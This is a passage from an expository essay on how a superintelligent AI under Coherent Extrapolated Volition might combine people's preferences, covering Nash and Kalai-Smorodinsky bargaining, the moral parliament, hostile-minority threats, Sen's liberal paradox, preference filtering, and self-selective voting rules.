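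Both bargaining rules also give less to people who are more cautious about risk. The second person's square-root utilities mean that they would take a quarter of the land for certain over anything less than an even chance of all of it. If they valued land as the first person does, Nash's solution would give them half instead of a third. Kıbrıs reports that, in general, a person gains under both rules when the other becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a prediction about real negotiations, where timid people settle for less, but harder to defend as a way of deciding what an AI should do for people. In this example, though, maximising the sum of utilities would give the cautious person even less.

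Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to contraction independence. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose Ann's favourite option, worth 1 to her and 0 to him, Bob's favourite, worth 1 to him and 0 to her, or a compromise worth 0.75 to each. If they disagree, both get 0. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both pick the compromise. If they then find a new option worth 1 to Ann and 0.7 to Bob, Nash's solution switches to it, because the product of their gains rises from 0.56 to 0.7. Bob's gain falls from 0.75 to 0.7 because a better opportunity became available to the two of them. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead picks a lottery with a 77% chance of the new option and a 23% chance of Bob's favourite, which is worth 0.77 to each of them.

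Bob's complaint would matter for an AI that keeps thinking of new futures, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule has a worse problem in a large population. With more than two people, Nash's solution maximizes the product of everyone's gains, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule still gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Suppose eleven people care only about getting a reserve, one cares only about getting a town, and disagreement is worth 0 to all of them. The reserve then has an 11/12 chance under Nash's solution and a 1/2 chance under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. The number of people who want something affects the result of Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule only through the disagreement point.

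### The moral parliament

The bargaining model most closely associated with CEV was originally a way to decide how to act when you don't know which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, credit the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested it in 2006 and described it informally in 2009. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates decide what you should do by negotiating and voting.

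In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, pasta with clams and lentil curry. She is 40% confident that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of vertebrates matters too, 10% that the welfare of all animals matters, and 20% that eating pork is always wrong. Her most probable theory recommends the pie. The pasta is most likely to be permissible, at 50%. But 60 of her 100 delegates strongly oppose the pie, ten strongly oppose the clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry.

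The delegates would have little reason to compromise if a bare majority could win outright. The model therefore has them bargain and vote as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes, even though the option with the most votes actually wins.

In the earlier example with groups of 51 and 49, if everyone votes for their own group's domination, each group expects only about half the utility of dominating, as under random dictatorship. All 100 delegates would do better by agreeing to vote for living side by side, which then wins unanimously. Without the trick, the 51 would have no reason to make a deal.

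This differs from random dictatorship because the delegates bargain first and no lottery takes place. Random dictatorship is only the threat that makes them bargain. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 LessWrong discussion that tried to make the model precise, one commenter proposed using random dictatorship as the disagreement point in Nash's solution.

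### One vote or many

Newberry and Ord prefer to convene the parliament for one decision at a time. This can produce majority cycles like the valley's, because when a vote has only two options, the delegates have nothing to trade and the larger side wins.

Voting on each choice separately can also waste opportunities to trade. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) gives an example with two equally likely moral theories and two choices: whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. On the first theory, preventing extinction matters a great deal, and killing one is slightly better than letting two die. On the second, not killing matters a great deal, and helping the homeless is slightly better than funding extinction prevention.

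In this example, outcomes are scored from −10 to 10, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome. If the delegates settle each choice separately, Nash's solution is to flip a coin for each, which is worth 0 on average according to both theories. If they settle both choices together, the money goes to preventing extinction and nobody kills anyone, which is worth 9 according to both theories.

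Deciding everything in one vote avoids both problems. Newberry and Ord consider this far too complicated for a person, but a very powerful AI might manage it. For CEV, the delegates could hold a single vote on what kind of AI should come next. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that, for moral uncertainty, bargaining is worse than adding up suitably normalised values, partly because its results depend on how one groups the decisions. CEV could avoid this last criticism if it put every decision into one vote.

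### From theories to people

Arbital applied the parliament to CEV to explain how a few people with a strong wish might outweigh many with a weak one. In its example, an animal-rights activist wants to prevent cruelty to animals. Most people would probably gain very little from such cruelty in a world with superintelligent AI, so a small minority could prevent it by using much of their influence on that issue. On this view, the activist doesn't need to seize control of the AI or have the protection of animals built into it from the start.

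The model changes when it is applied to people instead of theories. Bargaining between theories is only a metaphor, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say, and there is no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. With people there are such facts, including what the world would be like without the AI. People, unlike theories, may also suffer when they lose a vote.

The trick also fits CEV badly. The designers of a moral parliament can stipulate that the delegates don't know how the vote really works. But in CEV, the delegates represent people who are supposed to know everything the AI knows, including that the option with the most votes wins. The designers would have to make the delegates act on a belief that the people they represent would reject.

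### The one per cent who want a hell

*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes a more serious problem. It imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates vote for that punishment because they believe every vote gives it some chance, but they would give up this small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates would rather accept the lesser punishment than risk the worst one. So nearly everyone votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

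The lesser punishment can be extremely bad, because it only has to be much better than the worst punishment the AI can think of, and a very intelligent AI could think of terrible ones.

Yudkowsky's note on Arbital's page, also from 2023, gives a simpler version with numbers. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everyone but themselves, and the other 99% want a heaven. Compared with nothing, heaven is worth +1 to each of the 99% and hell is worth −100. If a random person decides, the 99% expect

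0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The 99% would rather have nothing at all than leave the matter to chance and risk the 1% creating hell. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources of the future for their own purposes in return for not creating hell, and the 99% would agree.

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail in the parliament, but that wouldn't help, because the 1% would choose hell for the others even if there were nobody to bargain with. The problem also doesn't depend on comparing different people's utilities, since each of the 99% only has to compare a lottery with nothing.

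It doesn't require billions of people either. A reviewer of the post suggested an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. If the other four think being spanked is more than four times as bad as cake is good, they would give up their cake to avoid a one-in-five chance that the sadist decides. In general, if a fraction q of people are hostile, the others would give up everything once the worst the hostile group can do is more than (1 − q)/q times as bad as the best outcome is good. If 1% of people are hostile, that threshold is 99 times.

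Nash's original model excluded this by assuming that neither person could affect the other's wellbeing without the other's consent, so the worst either could do was refuse a deal. That assumption fails under a random dictator, who can affect everybody without their consent.

Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start negotiation from random dictatorship. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see the point, potentially including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

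### A different starting point

The obvious fix is to choose another disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt list some candidates, including the worst outcome for each party and a fixed outcome such as doing nothing. How well these work depends partly on the bargaining rule, because the disagreement point only determines which outcomes people would accept, and the rule selects among them.

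To compare them, suppose the hostile 1% value hell for the others at 1, having all the resources at 0.5, and getting none at 0. Each part of the resources is worth the same as any other part, and doing nothing is worth 0 to everyone. The table shows what the 1% get:

| Disagreement point | Value to the 99% | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 1% of the resources | 50% of the resources |
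| Random dictatorship | −0.01 | 3% of the resources | 51% of the resources |
| Everyone's worst outcome | −100 | All the resources | All the resources, with a 33% chance of hell for the others instead |

Nash's solution is much safer here because it accounts for how many people are on each side. With random dictatorship as the disagreement point, the 1% get three times their share of the population rather than the whole future. But if hell were 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good, Nash's solution would give the 1% everything with this disagreement point too. The 2009 parliament didn't specify a rule, so nothing in it stops the 1% from holding out for the most the others would concede.

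Using everyone's worst outcome as the disagreement point is the most dangerous choice. It is worse for the 99% than random dictatorship, because it assumes they would certainly go to hell if bargaining failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt identified the same weakness in bargaining between moral theories, where a theory with 1% probability can win outright if the disagreement point is far worse for its rival than losing would be.

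Doing nothing comes out best in the table, but "nothing" is hard to define when the bargainers are people. It might mean the world as it is now, or the world as it would have become without the AI, which might include a war or somebody else's AI. In the second case, fanatics with an army would have a stronger bargaining position than fanatics without one. The comment on Arbital's page about power also raises the question of what a considerate person should do on becoming dictator of the world tomorrow. They could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is. People would have fair objections to both, and choosing a disagreement point means taking a side in that argument.

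### Allowing only changes that harm nobody

A stricter fix is to let the AI act only if nobody ends up worse off than at the starting point. No hostile minority could then harm anyone, whatever it threatened. But there may be no changes that meet this test.

In the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, one commenter described a kidnapper who gets much of his happiness from keeping someone as a slave. Freeing the slave makes the kidnapper worse off, so the rule forbids it. In the example with two groups, if the 49 already serve the 51, the 51 have the best outcome they can imagine, and any change that frees the 49 makes the 51 worse off.

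Yudkowsky's note considers people who genuinely want the reverse of what others want. If Bob's utility function is Ann's with the sign reversed, every improvement for Ann is a loss for Bob, so the AI could do nothing that Ann cares about either way. Among eight billion people, the AI might be unable to help anyone if each person had such an opposite, or if just one person hated everybody enough to regard any improvement in human life as a loss.

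Compensation would help with ordinary grievances, since an AI that creates enormous wealth could offer most people more than they stand to lose. But it wouldn't help with someone whose hatred matters more to them than anything the AI could offer. One participant in the discussion thought that actual people, given time to reflect and grow, wouldn't be like that, and was content for the AI to make agents worse off if they were. This is a reasonable view, but it means judging people's preferences as well as combining them.

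### Dropping the chance assumption

The remaining repair is to tell the delegates the truth, that the option with the most votes wins. The fanatics' votes for hell would then be no threat, so nobody would have to offer them anything. Cederborg acknowledges that his thought experiment depends on the delegates not knowing the real rule. But he points out that if they knew it, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else, which is the same objection he raises about the united 51%.

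The assumption that protects the 49 from the 51 also gives the 1% power over the 99%. A threshold that gave no chance to options with less than 5% of the votes would make the 1% harmless, but a hostile 5% could still demand everything if the hell they wanted was more than 19 times as bad as heaven is good. The threshold would also silence small groups who want to protect others, such as the animal-rights activists whom the parliament was supposed to help.

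The voting procedure treats these two minorities alike because both care intensely about something the majority would rather not give up. They differ in what they wish for, and Cederborg's remedy is to restrict which wishes about other people the AI takes into account.

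## Protecting individuals and minorities

Cederborg's remedy would have the AI ignore some wishes before it combines the rest. A more familiar protection is a right, which gives a person the final say over some private matter. But rights can conflict with the Pareto condition, and the attempts to resolve that conflict again raise the question of which wishes should count.

### Sen's liberal paradox

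Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly. Society should leave this to you, even if a majority would prefer that you sleep on your back. Sen turned this idea into a very weak condition called *minimal liberalism*, which requires that at least two people each have the final say over how society ranks at least one pair of options.

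His best-known illustration concerns two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd enjoys the book but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Prude would rather suffer through it himself than leave it to Lewd. Now suppose that each has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does:

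- Lewd prefers reading it to nobody reading it, so the collective ranking puts "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it".
- Prude prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, so the ranking puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it".
- Both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto condition the ranking puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it".

This is a cycle, and whichever option the AI chooses, it violates either somebody's right or a unanimous preference.

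The two pairs of options in this example have one option in common, but the problem also arises when they have none. Suppose Ann has the final say over A and B, and Bob over C and D. Ann ranks the four options D, A, B, C, and Bob ranks them B, C, D, A. Everyone else also prefers D to A and B to C. The collective ranking must then put A above B (Ann's right), B above C (unanimity), C above D (Bob's right) and D above A (unanimity), which is a cycle. If Ann and Bob both had the final say over the same pair, they would contradict each other whenever they disagreed. So no rule that accepts every profile can satisfy both minimal liberalism and the Pareto condition without cycles.

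The ways around Arrow's theorem don't resolve Sen's conflict between individual rights and the Pareto condition. His proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, so dropping that condition changes nothing. Knowing how strongly people feel doesn't help, because a right holds regardless of how strongly others object. Letting the AI leave some options unranked doesn't help either, because the rights and the Pareto condition force it to rank every pair in the cycle. An AI that adds up utilities with positive weights always satisfies the Pareto condition, so for some sets of preferences it must override somebody's private choice. According to the science blog Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung has since shown that the conflict can persist even if people understand and describe the options differently.

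### Ways to resolve the conflict

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that rights should be *alienable*, meaning people can give them up. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* presents this as a libertarian claim that is consistent with the Pareto condition. If Prude insisted that nobody read the book, Lewd would use his own right and read it, the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right, and the AI chooses "Prude reads it", which both prefer to "Lewd reads it". Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) similarly treats this outcome as compatible with liberalism if both men freely agree to it.

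A deal like this needs enforcement, because once Lewd has kept his side, Prude would rather put the book down. CEV also has the problem that nobody actually agrees to anything. The AI would infer that Prude would waive his right, so a person could lose a protection through a contract they had never seen.

Others define a right as a permitted action, unconnected to the ranking of outcomes. Lewd and Prude may each read or not read, and society respects their rights as long as nobody stops them. Suzumura traces this approach to Robert Nozick's work in 1974, which later theorists developed using game theory. If each man has his own copy, Lewd reads his and Prude leaves his closed. There is no collective ranking and so no cycle, but both men would have preferred the reverse, so the outcome violates the Pareto condition. Ungureanu argues that Sen's framework can't represent Nozick's rights, and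 that Nozick's reply to Sen is inconsistent with his own theory of natural rights.

This approach suits Yudkowsky's hope, in the 2004 CEV paper, that an AI would choose a small set of background rules that people could learn and understand, rather than optimise every detail of individual lives. People would then act as they liked within the rules. But a very powerful AI could predict fairly well what people would do under each set of rules, so choosing the rules would come close to choosing the outcome. If everyone preferred the outcome of a less liberal set, the AI would face Sen's conflict again when choosing between sets of rules.

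The third possibility is to discount *meddlesome* preferences, which concern other people's private affairs. If the AI ignores each man's preferences about what the other reads, it lets Lewd read the book and leaves Prude alone. Again, there is another available outcome that both men prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a less demanding version, in which the rule only has to work for profiles where people are tolerant. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend on people coming to respect one another's choices rather than on any rule. Extrapolation might make people more tolerant, but some would probably still care what their neighbours read, and the AI would need a way to handle those preferences.

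It seems right to set aside the Pareto condition in cases like this. The condition is appealing because satisfying a unanimous wish harms nobody, but here the unanimous wish exists only because each man wants to run the other's life. To make this exception, the AI must be able to tell which preferences are meddlesome.

### Filtering out malice

The case for filtering out preferences is strongest when they are hateful. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that the presence of a small minority upset them. If enough of them were upset, adding up utilities would favour removing the minority. Richard Hare, who defended utilitarianism, replied that no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of Jews intensely enough to outweigh the suffering this caused. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answers that the intensity doesn't matter, because one can always increase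 the number of persecutors.

Suppose persecuting someone gives each persecutor 0.001 units of benefit and does the victim 1 unit of harm. Then the total benefit to any group of more than 1,000 persecutors outweighs the harm to the victim. Counting the persecutors' pleasure at a hundredth of its strength only raises the threshold to 100,000, a small group among eight billion people. Chang therefore wants to exclude such preferences completely.

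John Harsanyi, whose theorem is the main argument for adding utilities, also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help that person hurt another. In his view, a sadist is still a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences should not be counted.

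Harsanyi also thought the utilities should reflect people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have with all relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. This is close to extrapolation, but he evidently didn't expect it to remove all malice. In CEV, extrapolation already drops the hatred that Fred would disown, and Harsanyi's filter would also drop hatred that people endorse on reflection.

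The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished *personal* preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from *external* preferences, which concern who else gets them. In his example, a white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his own chances of admission, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin would count only personal preferences because otherwise, he argued, your chance of getting what you want depends on how much other people respect or like you, as well as on what they need for themselves.

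The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring people's external preferences denies equal respect to those who hold them. Dworkin's filter also removes kind preferences, not just hateful ones. The animal-rights activist in Arbital's example, whose strong wish was meant to be able to outweigh a weak majority, would have no say on cruelty to animals. Chang adds that Dworkin would exclude even personal preferences that rest on moral views. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because they believe it is right, a planner following Dworkin would ignore that enjoyment and try to make them recycle less. Chang would count a moral view when people apply it to their own lives and ignore it when they want to impose it on others.

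The law school example shows a gap in both filters. The applicant who favours segregation only for his own advantage has no ill will toward anyone, so his preference counts under Harsanyi's filter, and it is personal, so it also counts under Dworkin's. Similarly, in the example where a group of 51 wants a group of 49 to serve them, the 51 may feel no hatred and just like having servants.

### Cederborg's rule

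*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* closes this gap. Suppose that someone has a preference about Steve. Under Cederborg's rule, the AI takes it into account only if at least one of two things is true:

1. The preference counts as concern for Steve's well-being.
2. Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The same rule protects everybody. A wish that Steve be someone's servant doesn't count unless he accepts it. The fanatics' wish to punish heretics doesn't count either, so they lose the threat that gave them bargaining power in the moral parliament. Unlike Dworkin's filter, the rule still counts wishes that come from affection. Its second condition also works like an alienable right, since Lewd and Prude can each approve of the other's wish and reach the deal they both want.

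The difficult part is deciding what counts as concern for someone's well-being. The person who has the preference may see Steve's well-being differently from Steve, and Steve may see it differently after extrapolation. The answer matters in ordinary cases:

| Preference | Well-being as the holder of the preference sees it | Well-being as the affected person sees it now | Well-being as the affected person would see it after extrapolation |
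|---|---|---|---|
| A parent wants to vaccinate an unwilling six-year-old | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| A judge wants to imprison a violent burglar to protect others | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count, unless the burglar would come to approve |
| A fanatic wants to hurt heretics because they deserve it | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| An inquisitor wants to torture a heretic to save his soul | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the heretic would come to agree |

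Under the holder's own view, the inquisitor's concern counts as long as it is sincere. Extrapolation might correct his belief in hell if it is a factual mistake, but he might also think that purity is part of a good life, and more facts might not change that. Under the affected person's present view, the parent's concern doesn't count. The designers could instead supply their own definition of well-being, but that would write a moral principle into the AI, which CEV was supposed to avoid. The last column gives the most sensible answers, and it fits CEV, which already relies on extrapolation.

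The judge is a problem under all three readings, because burglars mostly don't want to go to prison and the judge isn't trying to benefit them. The AI could still protect the public, perhaps with better locks or by confining the burglar, because the wish not to be attacked is a wish about oneself. But if a wish about oneself can justify confining somebody else, the rule protects people less than it appears to, because a persecutor could say that he only wants to live in a town where he never meets a heretic.

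Many political wishes are about several people. A wish to tax Rita to feed Paul shows concern for Paul, but it is also about Rita, who may object. If the AI ignores every wish that fails the test for anyone it affects, Rita can block the tax. If a wish only has to pass the test for one person, a persecutor can get around the rule by finding somebody who would benefit. The rule therefore needs a further principle about who may be made worse off for whose benefit, which is much of what people disagree about in politics. An AI that could feed Paul without taxing anyone would face this problem less often.

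Cederborg describes a large family of possible designs rather than a finished one, and he says that almost any common-sense reading of the terms stops the fanatics. The table supports this claim for that case. The rule is good at stopping plain cruelty, which is the worst danger, but it is much less clear how it applies to punishment, taxation and sincere paternalism.

### The reply in the 2004 paper

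Yudkowsky imagined that, after extrapolation, only 20% of people turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% might then pass a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including create and torture innocent minds. The rule would harm none of the voters, so only the 20% would object. He called it "a real possibility" that the 80% would disenfranchise the 20% under CEV as he then understood it.

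Yudkowsky still refused to write a bill of rights into the starting rule. The AI can't look up which rights are inalienable. It has to learn this from people, and if the programmers supply the list, they impose their own morality on everyone else. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that people's extrapolated volition would itself add a bill of rights.

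He had a similar answer to the proposal to filter people's values, extrapolating their compassion but not their hatred. The judgement that compassion is better than hatred also comes from people, so extrapolation should pick it up from their wish to be better. This answer works only if enough people have that wish, and the example of the 80% puts that in doubt.

As a final safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested that a *Last Judge*, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. The programmers could switch the AI off but shouldn't steer it.

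Giving each person an AI that follows only that person's extrapolated volition would avoid a tyrannical majority. Yudkowsky thought this might be a good final arrangement but not a good starting point. People who start with a collective procedure can use it to adopt an individual one, but those who start with an individual procedure cannot change the rules about who counts as an individual and how individuals may affect one another. Any mistake the programmers make in those rules would be permanent.

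His example is a six-month-old, whose own volition, extrapolated in isolation, might not include becoming an ordinary adult. An individual procedure would ignore the parents' wishes. (Unless well-being means only what the extrapolated infant would want, Cederborg's rule does better here because it counts the parents' concern for their child.) He admitted that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a starting rule that allows coercion. He chose the collective start out of caution, and said he would choose the individual one if an individual start could become collective but not the reverse.

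People who start with individual AIs could still agree to pool their decisions, and anyone who refused could stay out. Yudkowsky relies on the opposite change, from a collective start to an individual arrangement, which requires the consent of whoever controls the collective decision. If 51 people benefit from having the other 49 serve them, the 49 can leave only if the 51 let them.

The Last Judge doesn't adequately protect individuals and minorities, because one person has to recognise the injustice and can only reject the whole outcome, including its good parts. Leaving out a bill of rights isn't neutral, because the programmers are then choosing a collective starting point that already gives the majority power over everyone else.

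Yudkowsky's own test of fairness arguably supports a minimal protection against wishes to hurt others. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building an AI and honestly feared getting it wrong, and then tried to follow that advice himself. He wouldn't want them to write their own list of rights into the AI. But he would presumably want them to ignore wishes to hurt unbelievers, and they would want him to ignore wishes to hurt Muslims, who by his count are only a quarter of the world. Both sides can want this protection without knowing who would be in the majority, though they might well disagree about what counts as hurting someone. Without it, anyone who expects to be outvoted has a reason to stop the project, and one of the paper's stated aims was to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting rule.

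## Rules that choose their own replacement

Yudkowsky left a bill of rights out of CEV's starting rule partly because he didn't expect that rule to last. The rule would first be used to find out what people would want in its place. The power it gives a majority therefore matters most in that first decision, which determines how people make all later ones.

### A rule meant to be temporary

Yudkowsky describes an AI answering a series of increasingly broad questions. It could first work out how people would want it to extrapolate their volition, then what they think the code of a friendly AI should look like, and finally what code of any kind they would want it to run. The programmers therefore don't have to get the first version exactly right, as long as it works well enough to answer these questions, just as an AI must already be a fairly good programmer to improve its own code.

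Yudkowsky worried about building compromise into the starting rule because people might then be unable to change it. Suppose the programmers guess that any decision should need the support of 90% of people, and 85% would rather lower the requirement to 70%. Lowering it is a decision, so it needs 90%, and the programmers' guess stays in force for good. Yudkowsky wanted people to have to compromise when they write rules, but not when they write *meta-rules*, the rules about how to make rules. He also wanted people to be able to reverse every step in the starting rule.

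His remedy was to let "a sufficiently strong win" replace the starting rule outright, but he didn't say how strong. The programmers would be choosing a threshold for changing the rules, and economists have studied which rules and thresholds survive when people can vote on them.

### Rules that would choose themselves

Koray (2000), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorems*, considered a society that uses its voting rule to choose among voting rules. People rank the rules by the options they would pick, so someone who prefers farmland to a town prefers a rule that picks farmland to one that picks the town. A rule is *universally self-selective* if it always picks itself, whatever people's preferences and whatever the rival rules, when people who are indifferent between two rules may break the tie in its favour. Koray proved that among rules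 that treat all options alike and pick any option that everyone ranks first, only dictatorships are universally self-selective.

The reason is close to Arrow's theorem. Suppose a rule picks the town, and a rival rule would pick farmland. Everyone ranks the two rules as they rank the town and farmland, so a vote between the rules is a vote between those two uses. The rule selects itself only if it also picks the town when farmland is the only alternative. The winner under a self-selective rule must therefore win every two-way vote under that rule.

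In the valley, no rule that settles two-way choices by majority can do this, because the majority preferences form a cycle. Kemeny's rule, for example, picks the town. A rule that picks the option with the fewest first choices would pick farmland. Seven of the twelve people prefer farmland to the town, so they would vote to replace Kemeny's rule with this silly one.

A voting rule can lose to a reasonable rival. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (Hermida-Rivera, 2025) gives an example with five voters. Three rank four options x, y, z, w, and two rank them y, z, w, x. Borda's rule picks y, and plurality picks x. Since three of the five prefer x, plurality wins a vote between the two rules held under Borda's rule. With other preferences, people using plurality would switch to Borda's rule. The paper also shows that Koray's result holds even if a rule faces only one rival at a time, as in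 most real referendums on voting systems. If there is always a clear Condorcet winner, one rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally passes the test, the rule that picks that winner. However, that rule also gives a united 51% whatever it wants.

Koray's test may be too strict. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, object that a rule has to beat rivals no society would consider. They therefore allow only rivals that satisfy the Pareto condition. With three or more voters, only one new kind of rule then passes the test. It always chooses the option a particular person likes least among the options that meet the condition.

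CEV doesn't need a starting rule that always chooses itself, because the starting rule is meant to be replaced. The greater worry is that the rules might keep replacing one another forever, or stop only when one person or group has all the power.

### Thresholds that survive their own vote

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) studies a simpler case, where people vote on whether to change something or leave it as it is. The rule is a threshold, the number of votes a change needs. People don't yet know which questions will come up, but each has a known probability of favouring change, and each wants to be on the winning side as often as possible. A threshold of s votes is *self-stable* if there is no other threshold that at least s people prefer to it.

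If everyone is equally likely to favour change and the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only self-stable threshold. This holds even if each person favours change only 1% of the time. Whatever the split of votes, each person is more likely to be in the larger group than the smaller, so each wants the larger group to win.

Majority rule can fail when people differ. In one example, six of ten people each have a 99% chance of favouring change, and the other four each have a 1% chance. If exactly three people favour a change, they are almost certainly three of the six, so each of the six has slightly less than an even chance of being among them. If four favour it, each of the six has about a two-thirds chance. The six therefore want a threshold of four votes. By similar reasoning, the other four want a threshold of eight.

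| Votes needed for change | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 | The four raise the threshold to 8 |
| 5 | The six lower it to 4 |
| 6 (majority rule) | The six lower it to 4 |
| 7 | Neither group has seven votes, so it stays |
| 8 | The six want to lower it but don't have eight votes, so it stays |

(Everyone agrees that thresholds below four are too low and those above eight are too high.)

So the six replace majority rule with a threshold of four votes. The other four then have enough votes to raise the threshold to eight, where it stays. If the six looked further ahead, they would choose five instead, because the other four couldn't raise it from there.

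Sometimes no threshold is self-stable. In another example, three of five people want a threshold of two votes, one wants three and one wants four. If the threshold is three, the three people who want a lower one can reduce it to two. The other two then have enough votes to raise it back to three.

Societies can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for changing the rules. Barberà and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, with unanimity for changing the rule, is self-stable for every group of people. Their example of the opposite arrangement is California, where school bonds needed two thirds of the vote until 2000, but a simple majority could change that requirement. That year, 53.4% of voters lowered it to 55%.

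If changing the rules required unanimity, any one of eight billion people could keep the starting rule in force, which is the inertia Yudkowsky feared. Barberà and Jackson try to explain which constitutions last and say explicitly that they aren't judging which are better, but for CEV, a starting rule that lasts too easily is a defect.

### Which assumptions hold for CEV

These results rest on assumptions that CEV meets only in part:

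| Assumption | Does it hold for CEV? |
|---|---|
| People judge rules only by what they expect to get | Partly, since people may also care whether a rule is fair |
| The same people vote whatever the rule | No, because a new rule can add or remove people |
| Only votes or rankings count | No, because strong wishes should count for more |
| Everyone's vote counts equally (Barberà and Jackson) | Possibly at the start, but a new rule could change this |
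| People are unsure what they will want (Barberà and Jackson) | Only for questions the AI can't predict |

The first assumption matters because extrapolated people might refuse to become dictators even if they could. Koray and Slinko mention Houy's alternative approach, in which people value rules for their own sake and may reject a dictatorship that would benefit them. If extrapolation makes people kinder, they might judge rules this way, and then Koray's theorem wouldn't apply directly.

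The last assumption determines when a vote on the rules makes a difference. Suppose a change needs six of ten votes and only five people want it. Those five want to lower the threshold to five, but that also takes six votes, and the other five will vote against it. Barberà and Jackson conclude that once people know what they want on a question, changing the threshold can't help them. So where the AI can already predict everyone's wishes, a vote on a new threshold adds nothing to a vote on the question itself. But Yudkowsky expected some of humanity's future to depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, and for those the choice of a new rule could matter a great deal.

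### The 80% who exclude the 20%

In Yudkowsky's example, the 80% who don't care about fairness might rewrite the starting rule to include only themselves, or ensure that the other 20% grew up selfish too. Barberà and Jackson's model can't represent the first option, because every rule in it gives all voters equal weight.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops that restriction. Suppose each person is equally likely to favour either side of any future question, independently of everyone else. Gafni proves that if people who are indifferent between two rules may vote for either, dictatorship is the only rule sure to survive, among rules under which more support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes always prevail.

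Majority rule can break down when people use it to change the voting rule itself. Under majority rule, Ann, Bob and Carol each get their way 3/4 of the time. Someone proposes that Ann's vote or Bob's vote should be enough on its own to pass a change. Ann and Bob would still get their way 3/4 of the time, but Carol only half the time. Ann and Bob have no reason to object, and if they vote for the proposal, it passes. Ann can then use her single vote to make herself dictator, so that she always gets her way.

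The first step depends on indifferent people voting for change. If they always vote to keep the current rule, a group of three using majority rule will keep it, whatever the group expects the future questions to be. A group of four or more can still replace it.

The 80% may exclude the others without being indifferent or hostile to them, because doing so gets them their way slightly more often. Suppose 101 people's opinions on future questions are like independent coin tosses. Under majority rule, each person gets their way about 54.0% of the time. If 81 of them decide to count only their own votes, their chance rises to about 54.4%, because each vote is one of fewer, while the other 20 fall to 50%. Anyone among the 81 who cares only about winning votes would take this small gain.

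A threshold above 80% would prevent this, but it would also let any 20% of people keep a mistake the programmers had made. Yudkowsky's "sufficiently strong win" avoids the second problem but risks the first, since 80% is a very strong win by ordinary standards. He accepted the risk because he thought an exception would make the design more complex and might rule out something that made more sense than the programmers realised.

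He also thought different starting rules might lead to different final rules, each the best by its own standard, and he didn't mind which one people ended up with as long as life under it was good. But a rule's approval under its own terms is weak evidence that the rule is good. For example, once the 80% have excluded the 20%, only the 80% vote on whether to bring the others back.

A more targeted protection would let an ordinary majority change most of the starting rule, but require people's consent before taking away their vote. This would add a right to the rule, which Yudkowsky refused to do, and it wouldn't stop the 80% from changing how the 20% grow up.

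### Successors that leave members out

A similar problem came up at two workshops in Boston, part of the MIRIx series linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the CEV paper. The participants were studying AIs that make decisions through a parliament of different value systems. According to one of them, they couldn't find a way to guarantee what they called *ensemble stability*.

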